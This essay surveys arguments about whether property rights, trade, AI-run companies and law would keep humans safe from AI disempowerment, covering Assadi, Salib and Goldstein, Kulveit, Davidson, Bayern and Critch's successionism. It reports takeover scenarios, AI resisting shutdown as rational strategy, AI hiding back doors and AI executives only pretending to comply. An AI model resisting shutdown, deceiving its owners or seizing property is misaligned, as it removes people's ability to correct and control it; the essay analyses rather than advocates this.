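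Assadi accepts that AI systems might not respect human property. A single AI system that could do everything for itself would not need anyone's trust. He put the chance of runaway improvement in AI software, which could produce such a system, at 5 to 10 per cent. AI systems might also become so good at coordinating that they could take human property and reliably agree never to take one another's. He doubts this, because even rational parties hide information and cannot always commit to what they will do later. The AI systems could jointly build another one to enforce their agreement, but one of them might hide a back door in it.

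This conflicts with an earlier argument for optimism. Kosoy and Shulman hoped that capable AI would be good at reaching deals, whereas Assadi's argument requires AI systems to remain somewhat bad at it. If AI systems could enforce an agreement perfectly, it might save the Earth if the systems served people, but it would also let indifferent systems rob people without risk.

### What happened in Russia

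Assadi's historical evidence comes from war communism, the policy the Bolsheviks followed between 1918 and 1921. They took over industry without compensation, requisitioned food from peasants, banned private trade and took steps towards abolishing money. In episode 48 of the podcast AXRP, a debate with its host, Daniel Filan, Assadi said that industrial output fell by 80 per cent, urban wages by about two-thirds and the grain harvest by 40 per cent. Moscow and what is now St Petersburg lost almost 60 per cent of their population.

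Economic historians confirm that the economy collapsed, mostly after the Bolsheviks took power. Harrison and Markevich (2012), in *Russia's Home Front, 1914-1922*, found that average incomes in 1917, after three years of world war, were still no more than 20 per cent below their pre-war level. By 1919 they had fallen to a level Europe had not seen since the Middle Ages. An earlier reconstruction of Russia's national income, Markevich and Harrison's *Great War, Civil War, and Recovery* (2011), found that the economy did better in the world war, and worse in the civil war, than scholars had thought.

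The timing fits Assadi's argument, but the civil war would have done great damage even if the Bolsheviks had left property alone. The Bolsheviks took grain from the peasants who grew it, and a peasant who expects to lose the next harvest has reason to plant less. In the future Assadi describes, by contrast, the owners live off shares and do no work, so they have no production to cut back. Russia's experience supports the claim that robbing producers is ruinous, but Assadi's argument also depends on the claim that robbing idle owners would frighten the producers.

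### A game between humans and AI

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein (2026) propose similar rights for a different reason. They model humans and AI systems as two players, each of whom can stay peaceful or try to permanently disempower or destroy the other. The AI's goals partly conflict with human goals, and it can anticipate what people will do. It has moderate power, so it might escape human control but would risk a great deal by fighting.

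Under present law, an AI system is its owner's property, so a company may shut down its AI and replace it. If the AI shares 40 per cent of the company's goals, the company would gain by replacing it with one that shares 80 per cent. The AI cannot achieve its own goals once it is shut down, so it has reason to resist, which gives people even more reason to shut it down. Salib and Goldstein conclude that the two sides are in a prisoner's dilemma and that each does best by attacking.

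They argue that the threat of punishment would not help, because an AI that already expects people to shut it down has little left to lose. A right not to be shut down would not be enough either, because people could not credibly promise to respect it as AI grew more capable, and whatever the AI gained from it, people would lose. The two sides could not rely on a contract not to destroy each other, because if one side broke it, the other would not be left to sue.

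Salib and Goldstein propose ordinary contracts instead. People might give an AI computing power for its own projects in exchange for a cure for a disease. Both sides gain from each deal, and the prospect of many more deals makes peace worth more than victory. The AI would also need property rights, so that it could keep what it earned, and the right to sue, which Salib described in AXRP's episode *44* (2025) as the ability to bring claims when others interfere unreasonably with contracts or property.

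The table uses invented payoffs to show how trade changes the game. Each number is what one side receives.

| Value of trade to each side | Both stay peaceful | It attacks and the other is peaceful | It is peaceful and the other attacks | Both attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 4 | 0 | 1 |

Without trade, attacking is better whatever the other side does. When trade is worth 5, staying peaceful is better if the other side is more than 20 per cent likely to do the same. When trade is worth only 0.5, attacking is again better whatever the other side does.

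Salib and Goldstein's proposal therefore depends on people having something to sell. They think people may remain better than AI at some tasks for a long time. Even if AI became better at everything, its time might be so valuable that it would pay people to do less important work.

But being able to trade does not guarantee a living. Suppose an AI earns $1,000 an hour designing medicines, and a repair would take it an hour. It gains by paying a person up to $1,000 to do the repair. If it can run another copy of itself for $2 an hour, however, it will pay no more than $2, even if the repair takes the person a whole day. The horses in Yudkowsky's example were in this position when their work became worth less than their hay.

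Assadi argues that people with nothing to sell are safe because other owners fear becoming the next victims. This argument does not assume that AI systems will want to buy human labour, so it is more relevant to the production web, whose companies need neither human workers nor human customers. Those companies also own property and rely on contracts with one another, so they might have the same reason for restraint even if their AI systems owned nothing.

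### The useful and the useless

Filan doubted that the Alaska example would apply to people who produced nothing. Alaskans work, could resist, and are in much the same position as other Americans. AI systems could adopt a rule under which everyone who does useful work keeps their property and everyone else loses it. Under that rule, the A systems would keep their property.

Assadi replied that newer systems would eventually make the A systems obsolete too. A rule that those who do not work shall not eat would then cost the A systems their savings, so it is bad for them, as it is for anyone who plans to retire.

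This reply works only if AI systems expect to become useless while they still own something. Filan pointed out that developers could design AI systems to be much easier to upgrade than human brains. A system with savings could then buy improvements and keep working. Assadi answered that people might be upgraded too, perhaps as digital copies of their brains. He also thought that changes in fashion and business could make a system obsolete even after technical progress had stopped. Filan did find it plausible that AI would keep improving long after it had overtaken people. That is enough for Assadi's argument if upgrades cannot keep old systems competitive.

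They then considered AI systems that would never become obsolete. Suppose these strongest systems do 60 per cent of all work, weaker systems do the other 40 per cent, and people do none. Assadi thought that if the strongest systems robbed people, the weaker ones might go on strike or demand higher wages. Filan suggested that the strongest could kill the weaker systems and run copies of themselves on the captured computers. Assadi said the weaker systems could threaten to destroy their own data centres first. He added that the economy might always need small, cheap models for repetitive work, so whoever killed the current ones would have to build more.

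But whoever built the replacements could train them not to strike. The threat of a strike protects people best while many independent owners control the weaker systems and nobody can quickly replace those systems.

### Slavery and the treatment of animals

American slavery shows that a property system can be secure for its members while excluding other people completely. For about two centuries, white landowners held secure title against one another while the law treated enslaved people as property. Because enslavement was based on race, the landowners knew they would not be enslaved next, and AI systems could distinguish themselves from people at least as easily. Slaveholders also had a reason to keep enslaved people alive, because they profited from enslaved people's work, but people who did no work would lack even that protection.

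Assadi draws a different lesson from slavery, comparing AI systems without rights to slaves and warning that slave revolts have ended in massacres of free people. In 1804, after the Haitian Revolution, Haiti's ruler Jean-Jacques Dessalines ordered the killing of the remaining French. Assadi thinks that denying AI systems rights would make conflict with humanity more likely by giving them all a common grievance. If they had rights and worked alongside people in the same organisations, he would expect alliances to include both people and AI.

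Alliances that include both humans and AI systems would make a war between AI and humanity less likely, but a group can lose its rights without one. Slaveholders competed for land and customers but still agreed on whom they could own. AI systems in rival companies could likewise agree that people should not own farmland.

Filan also asked about animals, since people respect one another's property but kill pigs without worrying that this sets a precedent for how something more powerful might treat them. Assadi replied that people don't trade with most animals because animals cannot understand an offer. If ants could, people might pay them to clean the insides of pipes. AI systems and people can talk to each other, and Assadi thinks a great difference in sophistication need not prevent them from sharing a legal system. For example, Amazon does not take ice cream from a man selling it on the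 beach, even though he may never understand Amazon's methods of organisation.

Filan thought one could at least say that pigs want to stay alive. Assadi said pigs do not reciprocate, since animals readily kill one another and sometimes kill people. He also argued that most people have never considered that AI might judge them by how they treat weaker creatures, whereas AI systems will know that more capable systems are coming.

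People who work on the dangers of AI do know this, so their behaviour is a small test of the argument. Filan thought that they were more likely than the general population to be vegetarian, but that most of them still ate meat. Assadi said that perhaps he should become a vegetarian again. Their behaviour suggests that agents can expect more powerful successors and still not change how they treat the weak. The test is rough because no future AI has agreed to follow their example, whereas AI systems in a shared legal system could see whether others were keeping its rules.

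### Tasmania and the Cherokees

Assadi regards the British settlement of Tasmania in the nineteenth century as the most plausible case of people benefiting from taking everything. Settlers and Aboriginal Tasmanians fought over the land, and the British moved most of the survivors to Flinders Island, where many died. Assadi gives two reasons why people need not expect the same from AI. The technological gap between the two groups was enormous from the start, and they had never shared a system of property. He also says there was no Tasmanian authority for the settlers to negotiate with. He acknowledges that some of this history is uncertain, including how much technology the Tasmanians had lost during their long isolation. He calls Aboriginal Tasmanians basically extinct, apart from a small population descended from Tasmanian women and seal hunters. Many other people say they are Aboriginal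 Tasmanians, but he believes, without citing a study, that genetic evidence does not support their claim.

The case is also a problem for his argument because the settlers' own property system survived. The settlers did not stop farming or investing for fear that they would be next. AI systems might react the same way if they came to see people as outsiders.

The Cherokees are a better test of whether a shared legal system protects the weaker group. They had treaties with the United States and had adopted modern farming and a government similar to the American one. President Andrew Jackson's government forced them off their land anyway. Assadi argues that this was a mistake even by selfish standards, because it taught other tribes not to trust American promises and made later wars more costly. But the United States did not collapse, and the Cherokees did not get their land back.

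Filan worried that one such mistake could set off others. He suggested that each AI might have a 0.5 per cent chance of starting to take human property, and that once one did, the others would have less reason to hold back. With 100 AIs acting independently, the chance that at least one would start is about 39 per cent. Assadi found this somewhat concerning, but said the others might police the offender to protect the system. The federal government could have done this by stopping settlers from invading Cherokee land, but it didn't have the police to do so and, under Jackson, didn't want to.

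Partial seizure may be a greater danger than total seizure. Thomas Jefferson had an earlier plan to persuade and pressure tribes to take up modern farming and sell the land they no longer needed. Assadi says this farming might have needed only a tenth of their land. He thinks the plan was economically rational, though he does not call it just. AI systems could force a similar sale on people, whose survival would then depend on how much farmland and water they kept.

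### Taxing people off the land

An AI majority could also use taxes to take people's land without breaking any property law. A flat that houses one family could hold racks of computers that earn far more than the family does. If a tax on land rose with what the most profitable user could earn there, the family would have to sell.

The tax could apply equally to everyone and still fall mainly on people. The world has about 2,000 square metres of cropland per person, while a rack of computers takes up two or three square metres. At $10 per square metre, the yearly tax would be $20,000 on the land that feeds one person and at most $30 on the rack. People who owned no farmland would pay the tax through higher food prices.

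Assadi does not discuss such a tax, in the essay or on AXRP, but his general argument suggests a reply. AI systems that tax idle owners into ruin could be taxed into ruin themselves when they become idle. This reply works well against a tax on savings, which every idle AI would have to pay, but much less well against a tax on land, because an idle AI could keep its savings in shares and would need only a little space in a data centre.

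Economic growth offers better protection. If a person's $100,000 of shares rose a hundredfold with the economy, a 5 per cent return would give her $500,000 a year, and she could easily pay $20,000 in tax. Someone with no shares could not pay. The tax could therefore starve billions long before it threatened the richest, and it would cause extinction only if it grew until even they could not pay it. The AI majority would also need the power to set taxes. Salib and Goldstein leave political rights out of their proposal because they think peace probably doesn't require them.

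### What secure title leaves out

Even if AI systems never took anyone's house, land or shares, people could still die. At the end of Critch's story, the companies use up the oxygen and drinking water while people still own their homes.

Forest animals are already in a similar position. Filan mentioned sloths, which lose their habitat to people who have nothing against them. Assadi replied that sloths cannot understand land ownership or negotiate for a reserve. People can do both, but a reserve would not save them if companies outside it ruined the air.

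Owners can already sue polluters who interfere unreasonably with the use of their land, but courts often award money instead of stopping the pollution. In *Boomer v. Atlantic Cement Company* (1970), neighbours of a cement plant near Albany complained of dirt, smoke and vibration. New York's highest court allowed the plant, which had cost more than $45 million, to keep running if it paid them $185,000 for the permanent damage. Payment can be a sensible remedy when the neighbours can move, but it would be useless to people if pollution made the air unbreathable everywhere.

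A right to a habitable environment would therefore have to let people stop the damage, whatever compensation a company offered. Like a limit on industrial heat, it would have to cover the combined effect of all companies, but it would also have to protect oxygen, farmland and clean water. People would have to hold the right simply by being alive, so that they could not lose it by selling their land or failing to pay a tax. In 2022 the United Nations General Assembly recognised a human right to a clean, healthy and sustainable environment, but its resolution does not bind governments.

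Assadi's argument gives AI systems much less reason to respect this right than to respect title. An AI that sees others seize a house may fear for its own property, but it has no similar reason to worry when the oxygen runs out, because it doesn't need oxygen. The precedent would worry it only if the rule were broader and barred anyone from destroying the conditions another owner needs to survive. Obsolete AI systems might want such a rule, because they could depend on old chips, spare parts and a kind of power supply that newer systems no longer used. The rule would also protect people if the law counted air, water and food among those conditions.

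## How owners could keep their title and lose control

People whose property is secure may still be unable to direct what they own. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this could happen across a whole economy even if no AI system tried to seize power.

### From a smaller share to an empty shop

Household spending makes up about 70 per cent of the American economy, and pay for work about 60 per cent. A shopper can buy coffee because farmers, lorry drivers and baristas want to earn money, and she can afford it mainly because she works too. Kulveit and colleagues think the economy's dependence on people as workers and customers protects them far more than boycotts or strikes do. Without wages, people could buy less, and companies would have less reason to make what people need.

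The paper describes two stages of disempowerment. In the first, relative disempowerment, people grow richer but their share of the economy shrinks. If household spending doubled while the economy grew a hundredfold, the household share would fall from 70 per cent to 1.4 per cent. Shops would be full and economic statistics would be excellent, so few people would notice that nearly all investment was going to what machines need. In the second, absolute disempowerment, people struggle to get food and shelter in an economy that still looks rich.

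The first stage could lead to the second if machines outbid people for land and energy. A hectare of wheat yields about 3.5 tonnes a year, which sells for $700 at $200 a tonne. A solar farm on the same hectare might average 10 watts per square metre, counting the gaps between panels, and sell $26,000 of electricity a year at $30 per megawatt-hour. High construction costs and limited human demand for electricity have kept panels from replacing wheat. An automated economy could remove both limits.

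Suppose robots built solar panels so cheaply that a solar company could pay $10,000 a year in rent for a hectare. A farmer would have to pay the same to keep the field, so wheat would cost about $3,000 a tonne. Enough wheat to meet one person's calorie needs for a year, roughly 250 kilograms, would cost about $760 instead of $50. A family with $50,000 a year in dividends could afford it, but someone living on $2 a day could not. The landowner might be an ordinary person who wished nobody harm. Entertainment and other products of cheap computing might become abundant at the same time.

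Kulveit and colleagues also expect markets to stop maintaining supply chains that only people need. The danger is greatest where people and machines depend on the same facilities. Suppose a port earns half its income from grain ships. Years later the grain trade brings in as much money as before, but that is now only 1 per cent of the port's income, and the owner wants the berths for machine parts. The grain merchants could build another port, but they would have to compete with the machine companies for land, cranes and steel. People's smaller share of spending doesn't cause the problem by itself, since a baker with the same customers can carry on however many data centres open nearby.

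People might also be unable to step in. The paper predicts that AI systems will work too fast, on too large a scale and in too complex a way for people to supervise closely. Companies that insisted on supervision would fall behind, like the boards with check-ins in Critch's story. Companies and students would stop investing in human skills that they expected AI to replace, so fewer people would be able to take the work back.

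### Who receives the income

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the AI researcher Tom Davidson disputes the claim that people would lose economic power if they lost their wages. When wages end, the income goes to the owners of capital, who are people, though only a small fraction of the population. If AI systems did earn wages, competition from new copies might push their pay down to the cost of running them, leaving them nothing to save. If they earned more, governments could tax away over half of it and give the money to people.

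Davidson also sees no reason why competition would force people to let AI systems own capital. An owner can keep up with rivals by telling an aligned system to make as much money as possible and never checking on it. He compares keeping people in charge of important decisions to letting a 10-year-old make them. People could deal with problems as they emerged, and could at least demand that the systems keep them alive, which decently aligned systems would do.

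The paper's story might depend on AI that is somewhat misaligned but not trying to seize power. Davidson doubts that AI would stay that way, because millions of AIs doing research, thinking more than 100 times as fast as people, would have years to improve alignment. If they sabotaged the work, the danger would instead be an ordinary AI takeover. He allows that alignment might keep getting harder as AI became more capable, in which case the research might never catch up.

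Jan Kulveit replied that Davidson was roughly relying on everyone owning index funds and the state taxing AI. Both depend on governments continuing to enforce property and tax law. An index fund buys shares in every company on a published list, usually of publicly traded companies, and Kulveit thought it would be hard for one to track an economy that was changing so radically. Davidson answered that people could have AI systems invest for them, much as venture capitalists do now. Another participant, replying for Kulveit, pointed out that at the time most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, even with an AI adviser.

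Suppose listed companies make up 90 per cent of the value of all companies and grow tenfold, while unlisted ones grow a thousandfold. A household that owns only an index fund becomes 10 times as rich, but its share of the value of all companies falls to about 9 per cent of what it was. This would happen even if every AI system were perfectly loyal.

Kulveit's other example was His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, the British tax authority. Its predecessors have collected customs since about the thirteenth century. Kings once had a large say in what these officials collected and could spend the money, but now the authority only bears the king's title. One reader objected that kings had not lost their power quietly, since Charles I was executed and James II was deposed. The reader thought the equivalent would be a violent AI takeover in some countries, followed by surrender in others. Still,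 the British monarchy shows that someone can remain an owner in name for centuries without having control. The king also still has plenty to eat, partly because the people who took over his powers need farmland too.

### One household's index fund

Suppose a retired couple have $200,000 in an index fund that holds shares in 500 companies. They want those companies to leave farmland alone.

The fund owns the shares, so its manager casts the votes. The manager has promised to track the index cheaply, so it can't sell a company's shares just because the company builds on fields. Some managers let investors choose between several voting policies, but the couple have an average of only $400 in each company, which gives them four votes in every billion if the company is worth $100 billion.

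Suppose millions of other investors agree with them, and the fund votes for a resolution to protect farmland. The resolution passes, but the board manages the company and can usually treat such a vote as advice. This board follows the advice and tells its AI chief executive not to build on farmland. The executive stops building there and buys electricity from another company. That company's AI system offers the lowest price because it has covered fields abroad with solar panels. The contract covers the price and delivery dates but not land.

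| Handover | How the instruction gets lost | Does the AI have to be misaligned? |
|---|---|---|
| Couple to fund manager | The manager votes for higher returns | No |
| Fund manager to board | The board treats the vote as advice | No |
| Board to AI executive | The executive follows the wording and knowingly defeats its purpose | Yes |
| AI executive to AI supplier | The supplier serves its own board, which never gave the instruction | No |

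An intent-aligned executive would tell the board that the new contract defeated the purpose of its policy. The directors could then buy more expensive electricity elsewhere or keep the cheap contract despite the warning.

The fund owns a piece of nearly every large company, so it ordinarily loses money and has a reason to object when one company's pollution hurts the others. In a production web, however, the other companies need no food and employ no people. Losing farmland would barely reduce their profits, so a manager who looked only at returns would have no reason to object.

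An AI adviser of the kind Davidson describes could trace the electricity back to the fields and tell the couple what had happened, but it could not give them more votes. Selling their investment in the fund would leave the panels in place. A law against building on farmland would work better if it covered the country where the fields were, because it would bind the supplier directly.

A founder who owns most of the company has much more control than the couple, because she can replace the directors and have the new board tell the executive to cancel the contract. The length of the chain is therefore a much better explanation of how small investors lose control than of how the largest owners would.

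### Companies with no human owner

The couple at least have a legal claim on the companies. In *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (2019), the law professor Shawn Bayern argues that American law already lets a company operate with no human owner. His argument uses the limited liability company (LLC), whose owners, called members, can run it by almost any rules they write into a private operating agreement.

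The founder sets up an LLC as its only member. She writes an operating agreement under which the company does whatever a piece of software decides, and gives the company the software and the computers it runs on. Then she resigns as a member. The company can still own property, sign contracts and go to court, but it has no members to overrule the software.

More than 20 states base their LLC statutes on a model law that normally dissolves an LLC after 90 days without a member. But the operating agreement can change or remove that limit, as Bayern explains in *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law* (2019). New York allows 180 days or another period set by the agreement. If a court insisted that every LLC have a member, the founder could create two LLCs and make each the sole member of the other.

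Matthew Scherer, the main critic of Bayern's reading, argues that courts would not accept it. New York's statute, for example, defines an LLC as an organisation of "one or more persons". Bayern replies that a definition does not override the rules that follow it, and that Virginia's statute allows an LLC to start without members and sets no default deadline for finding one. Courts could still side with Scherer, and a legislature could change the law to prevent this. The legal scholar LoPucki accepts Bayern's reading in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) and warns that companies without human controllers would greatly increase the danger from AI.

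Delaware has a stricter rule for corporations, whose directors must all be human. The directors can still leave most decisions to an AI executive, as the boards in Critch's story do.

Bayern also asks whether a company with no members really differs from one with thousands who can act only by unanimous vote. In the second kind, the members own the whole company but have almost no control over it. Suppose a company has 1,000 members, and each is 99 per cent likely to support a rule protecting farmland. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them agree is about one in 23,000. The software could follow the operating agreement exactly while nearly all the owners wished it would do something else. But someone has to write such an agreement, and investors who understood it would have good reason to ask for an easier way to change it.

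### AI-run corporations with human owners

Others want the law to keep human owners but let AI run the company. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose a new kind of company, the algorithmic corporation or A-corp. They mainly want to identify who is responsible when AI causes harm. In their opening example, a home assistant creates 17 copies of itself to speed up the internet connection, and the copies work with several other AI systems. Months later the FBI tells the homeowner that her network has been using a defence contractor's network, and nobody can work out which system was responsible.

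An A-corp would have to register its human owners. It could own property, make contracts and go to court, and each of its actions would carry a digital certificate identifying the company. Arbel and colleagues think the law should eventually require AI agents to act through A-corps whenever they deal with the public.

An A-corp separates title from everyday control by design. Its human owners would give the company's master key to an AI manager. Whoever holds this key can spend the company's money, sign its contracts and settle its lawsuits. The manager can also give other systems narrower powers, such as permission to spend up to $100. The owners would normally risk only what they had invested.

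Arbel and colleagues expect an A-corp's goals to generally match those of its top AI managers, and they accept that the managers' goals may differ from the owners'. They rely on the law to restrain the managers. Suppose an A-corp could make $5 million by draining the groundwater under a farming region, and a court would fine it $10 million. A manager that wanted money for any purpose would leave the water alone, even if it cared nothing for the farmers. The law could therefore protect farmland and water even from disloyal managers, if it prohibited the damage and courts could collect the fines.

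Owners would keep one powerful remedy. They could take out all the assets as dividends and close the company, though they might hesitate if it was profitable. Arbel and colleagues suggest that an owner might even let the managers spend some of the assets on goals of their own, as a kind of salary. Closing the company would also do little to protect the groundwater if a competitor took over its customers and drained the same region.

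They respond to the worry about gradual disempowerment by arguing that the profits from automation have to go somewhere. Governments could tax A-corps and share out the money, and voters could keep AI out of critical industries or limit the size of A-corps that had not earned their trust. Like Davidson's reply, theirs depends on governments that still answer to people.

### Laws that deny AI personhood

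At least nine American state legislatures have introduced or passed bills to stop AI systems from becoming legal persons, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). Idaho passed one in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Oklahoma's House approved a bill in March 2026 by 94 to 2. Tennessee's governor signed another in April, according to AI Law Wiki's *News Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026), although The Regulatory Review still listed the state's bill as pending in June.

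These laws would block the route to robot personhood in Critch and Tsimerman's 2025 story, but they do much less to stop AI from running a company. Missouri's *HB 1746* defines a person as a human being or any entity that state law recognises as a legal person, and excludes AI systems. A company would still count as a person, and the software running it wouldn't need to be one.

Ohio is considering a broader bill that would deny AI systems legal rights as spouses, managers and property owners, according to *Most States Are Regulating AI Despite President Trump's Opposition to State-Level Laws*. *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood* (Ohio Capital Journal, 2025) reports that the sponsor wants to stop people from blaming their AI for what they do with it. A ban on AI managers could prevent a company from formally appointing an AI chief executive. But the company could appoint a person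 who approved whatever the AI recommended, and the AI would still in effect make the decisions.

The law of the state where a company registers usually governs its internal affairs, so Bayern thinks companies run by software could operate across the country if just one state allowed them. A state that wanted to protect its farmland could still regulate what companies did within its borders, whether people or software ran them.

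### Where misaligned AI is needed

Kulveit and Davidson disagree partly because they hold aligned AI to different standards. Kulveit means a system that does what its developer wants and approves, and handles conflicts between those wishes without serious failures. He thinks disempowerment could happen even with such systems. He expects a company's or government's AI to serve the institution instead of the person nominally in charge. Davidson asked why that person wouldn't see this coming and change the AI's goals, and why an AI that served the state would not pursue the state's official aims, such as protecting its people.

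As applied to most people, Kulveit's argument doesn't require misaligned AI. The retired couple lose their influence because the AI systems obey other people, and the price of wheat can rise beyond what a poor family can afford even if every system follows its instructions. If these effects went far enough, they could kill billions, but the largest owners would still be rich and able to give orders.

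Human extinction would require even those owners to fail to protect what they need to survive. If one of them orders her company to protect the farmland and water she depends on, and its AI system only pretends to comply, the system is misaligned. If the system obeys but companies she doesn't own destroy the farmland anyway, the cause could be a bargaining failure between owners whose AI systems all obey them. Obedient systems also wouldn't protect the farmland and water if the owners never gave the order.

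## Whether the people in charge would insist on a habitable Earth

The sceptics assume that the people who control AI will order it to keep the Earth livable. Shulman, for example, relies on leaders wanting to live. In 2024 Critch argued that a growing and powerful minority would not insist on it. He expects between 1 and 10 per cent of humanity to tolerate an economy that gradually stops serving people. This minority would keep gaining power from the change until AI replaced them too.

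Critch calls their attitude successionism. A successionist, in his sense, foresees that AI will lead to human extinction within the lifetimes of people alive today and accepts that outcome. Expecting AI to become a new species is not enough to make someone a successionist.

### Reasons for accepting extinction

Some of Critch's successionists think human extinction would be good, or at least justified by what would follow. Misanthropes may want to punish humanity for what it has done to the environment and other species. Some transhumanists, who want technology to turn people into something more capable, would sacrifice humanity for that goal. Others regard AI systems as humanity's children and expect humanity to make way for them. Critch suspects many people will find the sacrifice beautiful if they make it for an AI they love.

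He also includes people who have no particular view of AI. Some expect to die anyway and put their own goals or their tribe's first, much as tobacco companies get rich by making other people ill. Others focus on a short-term goal, like oil executives who ignore global warming. This makes his definition very broad. Honest AI advisers could do much more about a shortsighted executive than about a misanthrope, because the executive, unlike the misanthrope, would probably change course if he learned that he was about to die.

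Critch expects these people to form temporary alliances without having to agree on their reasons, or even state them. A founder who thinks AI deserves to inherit the Earth can work with an investor who only wants to die rich. Their AI systems could obey them perfectly, so Critch thinks making AI obedient will not prevent this kind of extinction. Christiano could not find the decision in the 2021 story that makes the companies stop serving humanity. In Critch's account, the people in charge of the companies decide to let it happen.

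### What successionists have said

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, received the Turing Award, the highest prize in his field, in 2025. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* reports that he has said succession to AI is inevitable, that the machines may "displace us from existence" and that people should not resist. In Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), he said that human understanding and consciousness "can go on without meat humans". When a journalist later asked whether he would be at peace with AI systems wiping out humanity, he replied, "I don't think there's anything sacred about human DNA," according to an article excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*. He compared AI systems to children and asked whether a parent would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing.

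Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher, told Jacobin that people with such views were "playing dice with humanity's future" and that he thought this should be a crime.

Entrepreneur Daniel Faggella organises symposiums on what he calls a "Worthy Successor", an AI so powerful and wise that people would gladly let it decide the future of life. One took place in a $30 million mansion overlooking the Golden Gate Bridge, according to a WIRED article republished by the Center for Genetics and Society. At another, in New York in September 2025, former congressman Brad Carson said he wanted AI to be a tool. Vox's *The people who want AI to replace humanity* reported that Faggella told him he was in "probably the only room in the country where most people disagree with you".

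The heads of AI companies have been more ambiguous. In October 2026 Elon Musk wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a great success for a "biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer's main software. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) reports that many readers took him to mean that AI should replace humanity. However, Musk did not say what should happen to the people.

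Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, used the same image in 2017. He wrote that people could be the bootloader and then "fade into an evolutionary tree branch", or they could merge with AI, which he called probably the best case. Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions* argues that such a merger would itself end the human species. That is a hostile reading, since Altman said merging could be as mild as becoming close friends with a chatbot.

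Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, thinks solar panels and data centres will likely cover the entire surface of the Earth, according to Obsolete's *My Cover Story in Jacobin*. This is a forecast rather than a wish, but the outcome is close to Critch's ending, and Sutskever has kept building AI.

### How common the view is

Critch thinks that more than 1 per cent of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10 per cent, would accept causing human extinction to achieve other goals. He bases this on conversations with hundreds of colleagues, whom he did not choose at random. If he talked to 300, that would be 3 to 30 people. Someone who tells a colleague that humanity should make way for AI might never act on it, and others might hold the same opinion without saying so.

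In a much larger survey of AI researchers in 2023, the median respondent saw about a 5 per cent chance that advanced AI would cause something like human extinction, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. One version of the question gave extinction as an example of an "extremely bad" outcome. The answers show how likely researchers think extinction is, but not how many of them would accept it.

Successionists seem to think they are few. Faggella's remark to Carson suggests this. In *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, Shapiro (2026), a former successionist, describes them as a growing but still small group.

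The view could still spread among the people with the most influence over AI. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* argues that people who build a technology they consider dangerous are under strain, and welcome any story, including successionism, in which they are heroes and the future is good. The essay describes successionism as less common than other justifications, such as the belief that it is better for responsible people to build advanced AI first.

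Giving up control is a more common idea than accepting extinction. In *Handing over humanity*, the writer Ruxandra Teslo (2026) recounts that an employee of a large AI company told her he saw no alternative to a superintelligent AI permanently ruling humanity. He did not want this, and his greatest fear was that everyone might die. She says such thinking is not unusual in San Francisco, though she had lived there for only three weeks. People like him might hand over the economy too readily, but they would presumably still want whoever ran it to keep them alive.

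### Two rival cultures

If successionists are this rare, they need a way to overtake everyone else. Critch suggested one in the 2021 exchange with Christiano. He imagined two competing cultures, A and B, that both have very powerful AI and want to preserve human values. Within A, a group emerges that puts efficient business ahead of those values. The change is so subtle that the leaders of A and B don't meet to stop it. The group comes to dominate public discussion in A, and its fully automated companies make A more productive than B.

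By the time A threatens B, A's leaders have little power over the efficiency group. B's leaders respond by letting a similar group grow in B. People who do not care about human survival end up in charge of both cultures. Their AI systems serve them faithfully until these people eventually lose control too, through carelessness or by choice.

Christiano asked why the efficiency group, which values power for its own sake, would outcompete people who value human life, when those people can also invest their money and gain influence. Critch answered that the easiest way for others to gain influence would often be to copy the group's companies or invest in them. Each copy would add another organisation with the same simple aim, and he thought organisations that shared one aim would cooperate better than those with many different aims. The group would also have a reason to hide where this was leading.

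Christiano accepted that the group would have an advantage once copying it was the best strategy, but he still wanted to know why it had been better at gaining influence in the first place.

The advantage would have to be large. If successionists owned 1 per cent of the world's capital, the ratio of their wealth to everyone else's would have to rise by about 26 per cent a year for them to own half of it within 20 years. If they started with 10 per cent, the ratio would have to rise by about 12 per cent a year. Loving power doesn't give investors that advantage, because people saving for their grandchildren can buy the same factories.

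Skipping supervision might let successionists outgrow everyone else. If careless companies doubled in size every year and careful ones grew by 60 per cent, the careful ones would shrink by 20 per cent a year relative to the careless ones, which is nearly fast enough for successionists who start with 1 per cent. But other people could drop supervision too, and they would still want to survive. They would have less control over their companies, as in Critch's story of the boards, but they would object when the drinking water ran low. Critch's story is therefore a better example of how people lose control than of how they stop caring about survival.

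### Industries that serve human bodies

Critch proposes strengthening the human economy, the industries that serve only people. Companies that earn their money from people have a reason to lobby for policies that keep them alive. He wants these companies to gain enough from AI over the next few years to keep pace with the machine economy. Humanity would then act as a special interest group and capture its regulators, as some industries do today.

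He chose healthcare for himself, and started a company with Jaan Tallinn and Nick Hay. Patients hire it to collect their medical records, research a health question and prepare them for a doctor's appointment. Critch thinks healthcare is unlikely to alarm rival powers. The United States would have little to fear if China's hospitals became much better than its own, but it might regard much better Chinese education or entertainment as propaganda. Developers working in medicine also have to work out how an AI system can look after people while respecting their choices. Other measures he favours include social movements that celebrate humanity and laws that require human involvement in industry.

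One reader asked how people could keep influence over regulators without economic, political or military power. Critch replied that, almost by definition, people must keep some economic or political power over machines to avoid extinction. He thinks they still have some in healthcare because they are its final customers. But patients have that influence only while they can pay. Another reader argued that machines can multiply so quickly that anything made only for humans will soon be tiny by comparison. Americans now spend nearly a fifth of their national output on healthcare, but that share would shrink if the machine economy grew much faster than household spending.

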